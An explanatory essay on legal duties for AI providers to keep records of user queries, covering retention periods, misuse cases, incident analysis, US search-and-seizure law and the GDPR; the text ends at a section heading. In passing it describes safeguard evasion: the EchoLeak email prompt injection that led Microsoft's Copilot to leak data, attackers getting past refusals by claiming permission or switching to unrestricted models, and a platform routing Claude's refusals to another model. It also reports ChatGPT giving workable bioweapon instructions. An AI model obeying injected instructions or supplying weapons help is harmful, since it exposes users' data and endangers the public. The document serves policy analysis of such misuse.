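# Requiring AI providers to keep records of user queries for misuse investigations

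## What providers record and what investigators need

A retention duty legally requires a company that runs an AI model to keep, for a set time, records of the requests it answers, so that they can be used after something has gone wrong. Police may want to trace an extortion attempt, or a regulator may want to know why an automated assistant sent a customer's files to a stranger. Banks and, in many countries, telephone companies already have similar duties. An early version of the idea for AI appears in a 2020 paper by Javadi and colleagues on detecting misuse of AI cloud services, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) discusses it for AI agents.

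The prompt is what the user, or the user's software, sends to the model, and the output is what the model returns. Metadata is information about the request other than its content, such as the account, time, network address and length. A log is a stored record of requests. It may hold content, metadata or both, and anyone drafting a rule has to choose which a log must include.

### Keeping, scanning, reporting and handing over

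Keeping records, scanning them, reporting suspicions and handing records to the state are separate activities, though discussions of AI misuse tend to conflate them. Keeping a record means only that the log still exists on a given day.

Scanning means running software over prompts and outputs to look for misuse. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to break the provider's rules. Text that it marks as possible misuse is called flagged content. A provider can scan a request while answering it and store nothing, or store everything for a month without scanning it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement as layered. Fast filters check each exchange in real time, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews search aggregated logs for failures that the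 filters miss. Only the periodic reviews depend on an archive. The same paper surveys the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and finds that they vary widely in detail. For Google, it cites policy documents on the Gemini API that mention automated and manual detection of violations, which doesn't show what Google stores.

Reporting means telling an authority about an event or a suspicion, and some reporting duties are binding. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines do not set how long a company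 must keep the prompts behind its report.

Handing over records means disclosing them to the state, usually under a warrant, subpoena or court order. Investigators can obtain only records that still exist, so a retention duty expands what they can get through a court order, even if the law on who may seek one stays the same.

### The trail of one request

Suppose a travel agency (the deployer) runs a chat assistant on its website using a model run by another company (the provider). When a visitor types a question, the agency's server adds standing instructions (the system prompt), attaches a secret key that identifies the agency's account, and sends everything to the provider through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The model may output a request for a flight search before it answers, in which case the server runs the search and returns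 the results to the model. The server then shows the visitor the model's reply.

The provider may now hold several records. In its developer documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, outputs and classifier results, from "application state", the data that some features must store to work, such as a saved conversation. It classes account details, usage statistics and billing information separately as "system data". An encrypted intermediate form of the prompt may also remain on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. All of these records can be traced to the travel agency, but none names the visitor unless the agency passes on an identifier.

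The records that link the conversation to the visitor are in the agency's own systems, which may hold a login or network address, the conversation as it appeared on screen, and the flight searches with their results. If the assistant uses another company's tool, that company has its own log and retention policy. The visitor's computer may hold little more than a browser history. Installed programs leave more on a computer. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected files from attackers' devices and found that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a prompt log there.

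An investigator who sees only the provider's log can identify the wrong person. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records list that activity under the name of the key's owner. Identity checks on customers do not solve this problem, because the key's owner is a genuine customer.

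### How long the records last

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their default retention periods. The Anthropic figures below cover consumer accounts and come from the company's page *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026.

| Record | Default period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API: saved conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic consumer accounts: chats that the user deletes | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days |
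| Anthropic consumer accounts: prompts and outputs of flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic consumer accounts: classifier scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic's default retention period for business customers was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations. A 30-day rule now also applies to the company's strongest models.

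These retention periods are company policy, and either firm can change them. Most are maximums. A company that keeps logs for "up to 30 days" is telling customers that it will normally delete them by then, whereas a retention duty would set a minimum. Both companies allow themselves to keep data longer where the law requires it or where they need it to address abuse.

Under the consumer retention periods, investigators lose the evidence in an unflagged chat within a month of the user deleting it. Classifier scores can be kept for five years longer than the text, so someone investigating in the fourth year may learn that a system flagged a chat but be unable to read it.

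Some business customers use zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, with exceptions that vary by provider. OpenAI grants ZDR only on approval, and customers who use it are responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules. Some features still store data under ZDR. OpenAI also keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it. The company may, after written notice, make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have staff read it.

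### Why a single request is rarely enough

Much misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that developed guidance software for weapons and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow, buying goods for customers that included the Russian defence industry, sent requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each routine on its own. One operator in Bangladesh produced fabricated political news by rotating through 29 accounts.

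Probing is also hard to recognize from a single request. One AI laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, each trying a different way to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and then used the methods that worked at scale. Any one of these requests could have been idle curiosity, and only someone who could see them together would recognize an experiment.

Espionage and extortion campaigns can run for weeks. Anthropic reports that a lone French-speaking activist ran an intrusion campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, tracking 42 targets and breaking into at least 14. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days, an investigator who learns of such a campaign a week after it ends can read roughly its last three weeks. The provider will have deleted the records of the opening days, unless a flag caused it to keep them.

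Flags are an imperfect safeguard because automated systems can miss problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were production faults, not crimes, so the figure applies only loosely to misuse. If a provider kept only the queries its classifiers flagged, and they missed the misuse, investigators would find no record of it when a victim complained in the sixth week.

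Reading requests together also means reading a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic looked through 30 days of use that it linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it counted about 35 separate research projects, and the majority were routine civilian work.

One company's records are also incomplete when an operation uses models from more than one company. The operators of a network of fraudulent dating apps, also described in Anthropic's report, used Claude for the conversations, another firm's model to suggest replies to hired workers, and an image-editing model for the profile pictures.

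### What an incident investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues give the most direct answer to what a log should contain. They study incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a bank account. They sort the causes of these incidents, whether or not anyone meant harm, into system factors (training, design, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the material the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The term "cognitive" is an analytic convenience and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

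To test which causes were at work, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

- Activity logs: the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. They include system prompts, user prompts, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and metadata.
- System documentation and access: the exact model version, a record of changes between versions, and the settings needed to run the incident again. In severe cases this may extend to supervised access to the model itself.
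- Tool information: which tools the agent could use and with what permissions, what it asked of them, what they returned and which errors occurred.

In their scheme, the user's prompt helps mainly with identifying contextual causes, while the model's reasoning, its actions and the metadata help with all three kinds of cause. A rule that mentions only "user queries" would leave out most of what they consider informative. The written reasoning needs to be read with some caution because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

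Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their worked example. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant obeyed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out why, an investigator would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs, as well as documentation of the defences before and after the repair.

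They recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, along with timestamps, location data, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component. They don't set a specific number of days, but point to the 30-day defaults of 2025 as a model and propose an initial period that a company can extend if an investigation needs it. In their view, companies should keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can spend the user's money or handles material about weapons. They concede that without regulation the proposal depends on voluntary adoption.

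They acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention (ZDR). They suggest strict eligibility criteria for ZDR rather than its abolition. Limiting who gets it could reduce the rate of some incidents, including misuse.

The framework fits accidents better than crimes. Anonymised identifiers are enough to establish why an agent failed, but a detective needs to link the identifier to a person, so somebody has to keep a record of that link. The framework still helps show why incident reporting depends on storage. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that has already deleted its logs could meet that wording with a report that contains very little detail.

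### A blocked grant application

One case in Anthropic's threat report illustrates the use of stored records. The company is reporting on itself, and it argues for data retention in the same document. It also withholds the names of the institutions and countries involved, so outsiders cannot check the account.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons. The text described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, although the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request.

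The investigation led to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and, according to Anthropic, used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide content. Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows from the platform's developers, who did their own work with Claude outside the ZDR channel, through grey-market resellers and false accounts. In that work, they referred to academic researchers as customers who minded being blocked, and they built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

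Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other laboratories and with governments. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It infers from later requests for editorial help, not from laboratory evidence, that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Any record of what the competitor's model answered would be in the competitor's logs. Blocking the request required no archive, but the case supports the claim that readable records help connect a single refused request with an organisation. It does not show how long records should be kept, because Anthropic does not say how old the oldest useful record was.

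### Where the provider's log stops

A model that runs on the user's own machine leaves no provider log, so a retention duty on providers would produce no record of its use. Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the account ended the design work but left the platform in operation.

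In such cases, the remaining evidence is on the devices. The prompt logs that Talos collected show attackers using AI to write malicious software, scale up criminal operations and search for vulnerabilities. The models' safeguards gave little protection, and attackers could often get past them just by claiming to have permission. When a model refused one Spanish-speaking attacker, the attacker switched to a version without such restrictions, which complied.

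The logs contain evidence of users' skill and intent. One operator told the model that a tool for flooding networks with traffic was for testing defences at home. Later messages suggested that the operator already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another, who ran a bulk-mail operation, argued with the model about whether the mailing was legal. A prosecutor would want this kind of exchange when knowledge of wrongdoing is in dispute.

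Device logs survive by luck, though, and they have gaps. Talos recovered one credential thief's instruction files, tools and results, but no conversation. Another operator mined cryptocurrency on hijacked computers and used AI throughout the same server environment, but the recovered conversations do not directly connect the AI to the mining tools. The bulk mailer's logs contain drafts of a four-message campaign but no proof that anyone sent them. A provider's copy of that conversation would have had the same gap, and an investigator would need the mail server's records to close it.

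## Choosing what must be kept, about whom and for how long

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) makes a detailed legal case for requiring AI companies to keep records, using American banking law as its model. It is a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation.

### The banking precedent

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report some transactions to the government. Under the current rules, a bank generally reports cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious, and files a separate report when it suspects a crime. It must keep most records for five years. Investigators need a subpoena or other legal process to get the records that the bank holds but hasn't reported.

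Bankers challenged the Act immediately, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered to the Court that the government could not directly access the records without legal process, that the duties covered specific categories of transaction, and that the records clearly served law enforcement. An AI rule could copy these features. Companies would keep records of specific high-risk patterns of use, and the records would have to be relevant to catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

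The commentary also suggests safeguards that banking law lacks. Automated systems would look only for signs of danger defined in advance, and companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. Companies would have to delete records after a set period unless a warrant required keeping them. Police could not use the records to pursue lesser offences found in them, and users could sue over improper access.

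These are suggestions, and the commentary does not say how many days the set period should last. The analogy to banks is also imperfect, because a bank can apply the $10,000 threshold by checking one number, whereas software has to read a conversation to decide whether it fits a high-risk pattern. A rule that covers only high-risk patterns therefore requires providers to scan conversations as well as retain records. A drafter who wants to require only retention has to define the records in some other way.

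### Why a duty to report is not enough

A lighter option is to require reports and leave storage to the companies, which is roughly how US law handles child sexual abuse material. An online service has no duty to search for such material, but if it finds any, it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2024, it must also preserve the contents of the report for a year.

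That freedom helps the law survive in court, because the US constitution's limits on searches bind the government and federal appeals courts have treated a company's voluntary scanning as private action. One of them, quoted by de Mello Barreto, stressed that companies are "free to choose not to search their users' data". But the same freedom gives companies a reason to stop looking, since they only have to report what they find. Meta reports material that it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot detect the same material on WhatsApp, which is encrypted by default. An AI company could similarly avoid seeing users' prompts by moving its models onto their devices or, if the technology matures, by computing on encrypted prompts.

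A duty to keep all content weakens a company's incentive to avoid looking for misuse, because it must store every conversation whether or not it looks. If the duty covers only flagged content, the incentive returns, because the company can shrink its archive by flagging less.

Providers that keep records must also decide what to do with them. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received workable instructions. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), experts in biology and counterterrorism judged that some of the answers could be used in mass-casualty attacks. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no federal law required it to.

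A rule that sent every alarming question to the police would report many health researchers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes the same investigation, says executives did not want the models to refuse too often for fear of blocking such researchers. But not reporting a user can also be dangerous. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes an account that OpenAI's misuse detection picked up in June 2025 and that the company banned without telling the police. Canadian police alleged that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

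In both cases the company had already found the conduct, so keeping records for longer would not have changed its decision. US law lets a provider disclose content if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. A drafter who wants to require referrals must write a separate duty with its own threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, but suspicion of a particular user would not itself trigger a report.

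### Which models

The argument for covering only the most capable models is that they add the most to the worst dangers and few companies run them. The rule would not apply to conversations with other models. This limit suits a law about catastrophic misuse, and it spares small companies the cost of a secure archive.

Requiring logs only from providers of the leading models is less useful for investigating ordinary crime. A fraudster can write convincing messages with a less capable model, and anyone who wants to avoid a record can choose a model that isn't covered. For a law meant to help police with extortion or fraud, it is better to base the requirement on the service a company offers, perhaps with an exemption for providers with few users.

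A drafter who wants a capability threshold needs a way to measure capability. Existing laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on building the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, that such thresholds miss a growing share of what matters. On the hardest benchmarks, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, well below the EU threshold. A model can also gain capability after training if its operator lets it reason for longer or try many answers. A fixed compute threshold in a retention rule would therefore need regular revision, or the regulator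 would need the power to bring models under the rule based on test results.

### Who keeps the log

Providers are easier to regulate than deployers because there are few of them, and each can see activity across many of its customers' products. Deployers number in the thousands, and many are small. But records kept only by providers would often fail to identify the end user. If only deployers had to keep records, a deployer that was itself committing the crime would control the evidence.

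The two duties can be divided between the provider and the deployer. The provider would keep prompts, outputs and a user code that the deployer sends with each request. The deployer would keep its tool records and the key that links each code to a customer. Investigators could then join the two logs without the provider learning every customer's name. The rule would need to require matching codes and timestamps, and equal retention periods so that neither log expires before the other.

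Cloud marketplaces complicate this division because the company that developed a model may not be the one running it, as when Google's cloud offers Anthropic's models. Ansari reports that Google documents a 90-day tier of abuse monitoring there and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models, including Claude models. Customers can also turn on request logging for such models, but those logs go into a database table that the customer owns. If a law refers only to "the provider", the developer and the host can each claim that the other is responsible. A clearer law would name the company that operates the service receiving the request and state whether a copy held by the customer counts.

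### All content, flagged content or metadata

Metadata is the least intrusive record and the cheapest to store. It can show that two accounts shared a network address or that one account sent ten thousand requests overnight. Ansari finds that all four large vendors in the survey already count usage for every request, so requiring providers to keep those counts would take little new engineering. But metadata cannot show whether a long conversation about malware came from an attacker or someone defending a hospital.

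Full content can settle that question, and Ezell and colleagues also want it for investigating failures of AI agents. But keeping it creates an archive made up mostly of innocent people's conversations, which brings legal and security problems.

Keeping only flagged content limits the archive to conversations that gave some cause for suspicion, which looks like a compromise. But the archive then omits any misuse the classifier misses.

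A rule can combine these options by requiring providers to keep metadata for a long period, all content for a short one, and flagged content for longer. It can also require them to preserve an account's other conversations once one is flagged. How much this helps depends on how long providers ordinarily keep conversations.

### How long

Suppose someone misuses a model from day 1 to day 120, sending ten harmful requests a day, or 1,200 in all. The provider's classifier catches a tenth of them, spread evenly over the period. A victim discovers the misuse at the end of day 150, and the provider immediately freezes its logs.

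| Retention period | Days of misuse still on record | Requests left if all content is kept | Requests left if only flagged content is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 61 to 120 | 600 | 60 |
| 180 days | 1 to 120 | 1,200 | 120 |

The 30-day log begins on day 121, the day after the misuse stopped. The 90-day log holds half of the misuse, and the 180-day log holds all of it.

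If the misuse lasts L days, the logs are frozen G days after it ends, and records are kept for R days, then R − G days of the misuse are still on record, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of L. To recover everything, R must be at least L + G, which here is 150 days.

G includes the time investigators take to act. If police in the invented case need 20 days to identify the provider and get a preservation order, the 90-day log covers only days 81 to 120, a third of the misuse. The 180-day log still loses nothing, because it had 30 days to spare. A fast procedure for freezing records can therefore partly replace a longer retention period, while intruding less on everyone else's privacy.

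Keeping only flagged content loses nine-tenths of the evidence at any retention period. Even the 180-day archive holds 120 of the 1,200 requests. Those 120 are unlikely to be a fair sample, since a classifier tends to catch blatant requests and miss careful ones. An investigator might see a few crude questions and no sign of the plan that connected them.

Suppose instead that the provider keeps all content for 30 days and, when it flags one request, preserves everything the account sent in that period and everything it sends afterwards. If each request independently has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of the first 30 is flagged is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The provider would probably start preserving the account by the end of day 3 and would lose none of the 1,200 requests.

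Real classifiers would catch fewer attackers than independent chances imply, because a wording that gets past a classifier once will probably do so again. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts, and with five requests per account, 59% of the accounts would never trigger a flag. If the classifier wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, a person who sends 20 innocent requests a day has about a 45% chance of triggering preservation within a month. A drafter could require several flags, or a human check, before preservation starts.

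No single retention period suits every offence. A short one works for an attack that victims notice within days, but fraud and espionage can stay hidden for far longer than the 30 days in the example. Choosing a suitable period requires data on how long misuse goes undiscovered. A drafter could start with a provisional period and require investigators to publish how often they asked for records that no longer existed.

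### Whose name is on the account

Record-keeping requirements need a separate rule on user identity. If a user opens an account under a false name, investigators have the complete conversation but nobody to question, however long the provider keeps the log.

The usual model is banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to collect at least a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to check them. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government apply KYC rules to compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips used to train advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of this, which would have made American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

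That rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirements. Its identity checks rest on a separate order from January 2021. Even if finalized in a similar form, the rule would not cover most AI use, because it applies to people who rent computing power, not to those who only send prompts to a finished model.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are harder to apply to AI APIs than to compute providers. Ansari points out that a compute provider deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. So far, identity checks on API users are largely a matter of company policy. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents in defined circumstances. OpenAI advises its business customers to know their own users but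 does not enforce this.

The September 2026 survey rates "authenticated account identity and request tracing" as currently deployable, because all four vendors have the technical basis in production. It also calls the mechanism "not full regulatory KYC". A company can know that two requests used the same credentials without having verified whose they are.

Ansari then rates the mechanism against adversaries with different resources and roles, and finds it adequate in two of the six combinations to which it applies, partial in two and inadequate in two. It is inadequate, for example, against a deployer with the resources of a state, which can run models on its own machines and never open an account. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on vendor documents from May 2026, and a second rater checked only seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms. They suggest that a legislator could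 require identity-linked logs soon, but that the logs would help catch careless offenders more often than well-funded ones.

Identity checks could be stricter for more dangerous uses. A verified payment method might be enough for ordinary use, with identity documents required for access to models that can give serious help with weapons or intrusions. For a business, the rule should require the provider to find out who owns and controls it, since a shell company can pass a check of its registration. Resellers should have to pass on their customers' identity records, or the provider won't know who those customers are. Providers must also keep identity records longer than query logs. US banks keep theirs for five years after an account closes. None of this stops a thief from using a stolen API key, but an accurate record of the key's owner gives investigators someone who can help trace the theft.

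### What existing texts require

Several legal texts already cover AI logs, but they bind different people and few concern prompts. Two of the most recent are American. State representative Richardson proposed a duty to keep flagged conversations in *House Floor Amendment* L.013 to Colorado's bill HB26-1263. The Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on 3 December for prosecutors who assess companies' compliance programmes.

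| Text | Whom it binds | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market | Automatic event logs under their control | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Automatic event logs under their control | Six months |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators in China | Network logs | Six months |
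| China's 2025 labelling measures | Services that supply AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request | Logs that include who received it | Six months |
| Colorado floor amendment | Operators of conversational AI services, if enacted | Interactions flagged as violating the section | Two years |
| Justice Department memo | Federal prosecutors | Nothing | None |

The EU duties depend on how an organisation uses AI. Hiring and credit scoring are typical high-risk uses, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it is powerful. Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever puts the system on the market. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is therefore the provider of that tool, and Article 19 does not automatically apply to the company that runs the model. The Act does not say that an event log must contain full prompts and outputs. Other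 laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone relying on a start date should check the Act as amended.

China's general six-month rule covers records of how a network operates, which need not include conversations. Its 2023 measures on generative AI are closer to a misuse rule. A company that offers such a service to the public and finds a user breaking the law must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The measures also forbid the company from unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify a user. China also requires services that generate synthetic media to verify users' real identities,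 for example through a phone number, so logs there are more likely to be traceable to a person.

The Colorado text is the only one in the table written specifically for flagged AI conversations, and it is one sentence long. It does not say who must flag conversations or how, so an operator that flagged none would not have to keep any records. It would give the state's attorney general the records "upon request", without mentioning a warrant or subpoena, although the need for legal process was one of the features that helped the Bank Secrecy Act survive. It includes the words "subject to privacy protections" but does not define those protections. The text is a floor amendment, so it has no legal force unless the chamber adopts it and the bill becomes law with it included.

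The Justice Department memo, which applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, creates no duty to keep records. The guidance "does not require the use of any particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure", as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). It may still change what companies keep, because prosecutors weigh the quality of a compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges.

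*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports on a memo in which Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to examine whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and decided, and what the system did. If a company chose zero data retention (ZDR), for example, prosecutors should ask whether that was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The memo also tells them to ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

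A business can therefore use ZDR and still answer these questions well if it keeps its own log of what it sent, what it received and what its agents did. A business with neither the provider's copy nor its own will need a good reason. A privacy law that required it to keep less might be one, and Robinson lists the treatment of such choices as a point still to watch.

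## Privacy law and the dangers of a stored archive

In the United States, a retention duty raises the constitutional questions of whether the government may make a company keep records about its customers and what police must do to read them. The Supreme Court decided both in the government's favour in cases about bank records in the 1970s. Its ruling that the government may require record-keeping still stands, but the Court has since made many digital records harder for police to get.

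### Why bank record-keeping survived

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Shultz*, a group of bankers, depositors and civil libertarians argued that a bank copying cheques on government orders acts as the government's agent and seizes its customers' records. The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that the record-keeping rules did not require banks to disclose anything to the government, which still needed legal process to see the records. The bank was also a party to every transaction it recorded, so it was not one of the "conscripted neutrals" that the challengers described.

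The rules before the Court were narrower than the Act allowed. The Treasury had first required banks to copy all cheques, then exempted those of $100 or less. An official estimated that this would exempt 90% of personal cheques. Banks could also discard some records after two years instead of the usual five. The Court declined to decide whether the records might expose members of the American Civil Liberties Union, because nobody had yet tried to obtain those records.

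Two of the six justices in the majority, Powell and Blackmun, warned in a concurrence by Powell that significantly extending the Act's separate reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

Like a bank, an AI provider takes part in the exchanges it would record, more so than a company that only carries email, because its model writes one side of every conversation. But a duty to keep every prompt and output would be closer to the Treasury's original rule than to the one the Court upheld, and conversations usually reveal more than cheques.

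### How the third-party doctrine shrank

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information that they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), on bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on dialled telephone numbers. The Bank Secrecy Act had required the bank in *Miller* to keep the records. The government could therefore order a company to create an archive and then read it with a subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause.

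Lower courts began to limit the doctrine in cases about private messages. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a man accused of fraud had a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by his internet provider. Investigators had asked the provider to preserve his future emails and later obtained about 27,000 messages without a warrant. The court required a warrant for email contents but allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on a statute.

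In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies. It extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had made Google search its users' location histories for phones near a credit union. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. Five justices compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

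The government argued that Chatrie chose to switch the feature on. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. It also refused to exempt short periods, partly because police could pick the hours they wanted from an all-encompassing database. That reasoning matters for a retention duty, which would ensure that such a database exists.

### Applying the cases to chatbots

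In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto applied these factors to chatbots in March 2025. Conversations can expose intimate thoughts directly, whereas location data only lets police infer them, and chatbots already had a vast number of users. De Mello Barreto considered the last factor the weakest, because people type their questions deliberately. That objection is weaker since *Chatrie*, in which the court refused to treat opting in as giving up privacy.

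The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a Pennsylvania state court ruling, made before *Chatrie*, that people generally have no such expectation in unprotected Google searches. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts stronger protection for material that users treat as their own, but notes that *Smith* and *Miller* remain good law. Chat content therefore has a better claim to protection than billing records.

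The federal Stored Communications Act may already require a warrant for prompts and outputs, as Stanford CIS (2026) argues. But the Act dates from 1986, and the legal process it requires depends on the type of service and record, so how it applies to AI queries is open to dispute. Drafters can avoid that dispute by writing a warrant requirement for prompts and outputs into the retention law.

Giving officials access on demand would be much riskier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers because it gave them no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. The hotels did not contest the duty to keep the registers. Colorado's proposed access "upon request" is open to the same challenge.

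Even a warrant may not protect everyone in the archive. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained one for the account of whoever had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. A suspect in a child exploitation case had described the prompt, then about five months old, to an undercover agent. A reverse search like this starts with a prompt and looks for the person who wrote it. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, considers this request appropriately scoped but warns that the technique could be abused. The same method could identify everyone who asked about abortion pills or a protest. *Chatrie* did not decide when such warrants are valid.

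### What the GDPR changes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs chat logs that relate to identifiable people. A statutory duty to keep those logs changes how the GDPR's main rules apply.

| GDPR rule | Without a retention duty | With a valid EU or national duty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The provider needs consent, a contract, a legitimate interest or another listed ground | Compliance with a legal obligation supplies the ground |
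| Purpose limitation | The provider may not reuse logs for an incompatible purpose | The law defines the investigative purpose, and other uses need their own justification |
| Data minimisation | The provider keeps only what its purpose requires | The legislature chooses the records, but they must still be necessary |
| Storage limitation | The provider deletes or anonymises logs it no longer needs | The law sets the period, after which keeping them needs another justification |
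| Erasure | Users can demand deletion in several circumstances | The provider can refuse while the duty requires the record |

The GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law. An American provider ordered under US law to keep Europeans' chats might therefore have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, and users can object to that. A US rule should specify whether it covers users abroad and what happens when their law requires deletion.

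Even a record-keeping duty imposed by EU law must be proportionate. Many conversations reveal health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, for which the GDPR requires a further justification, such as a substantial public interest backed by specific safeguards. A general archive would contain such conversations, since the provider cannot reliably remove them without reading them.

### Europe's rulings on blanket retention

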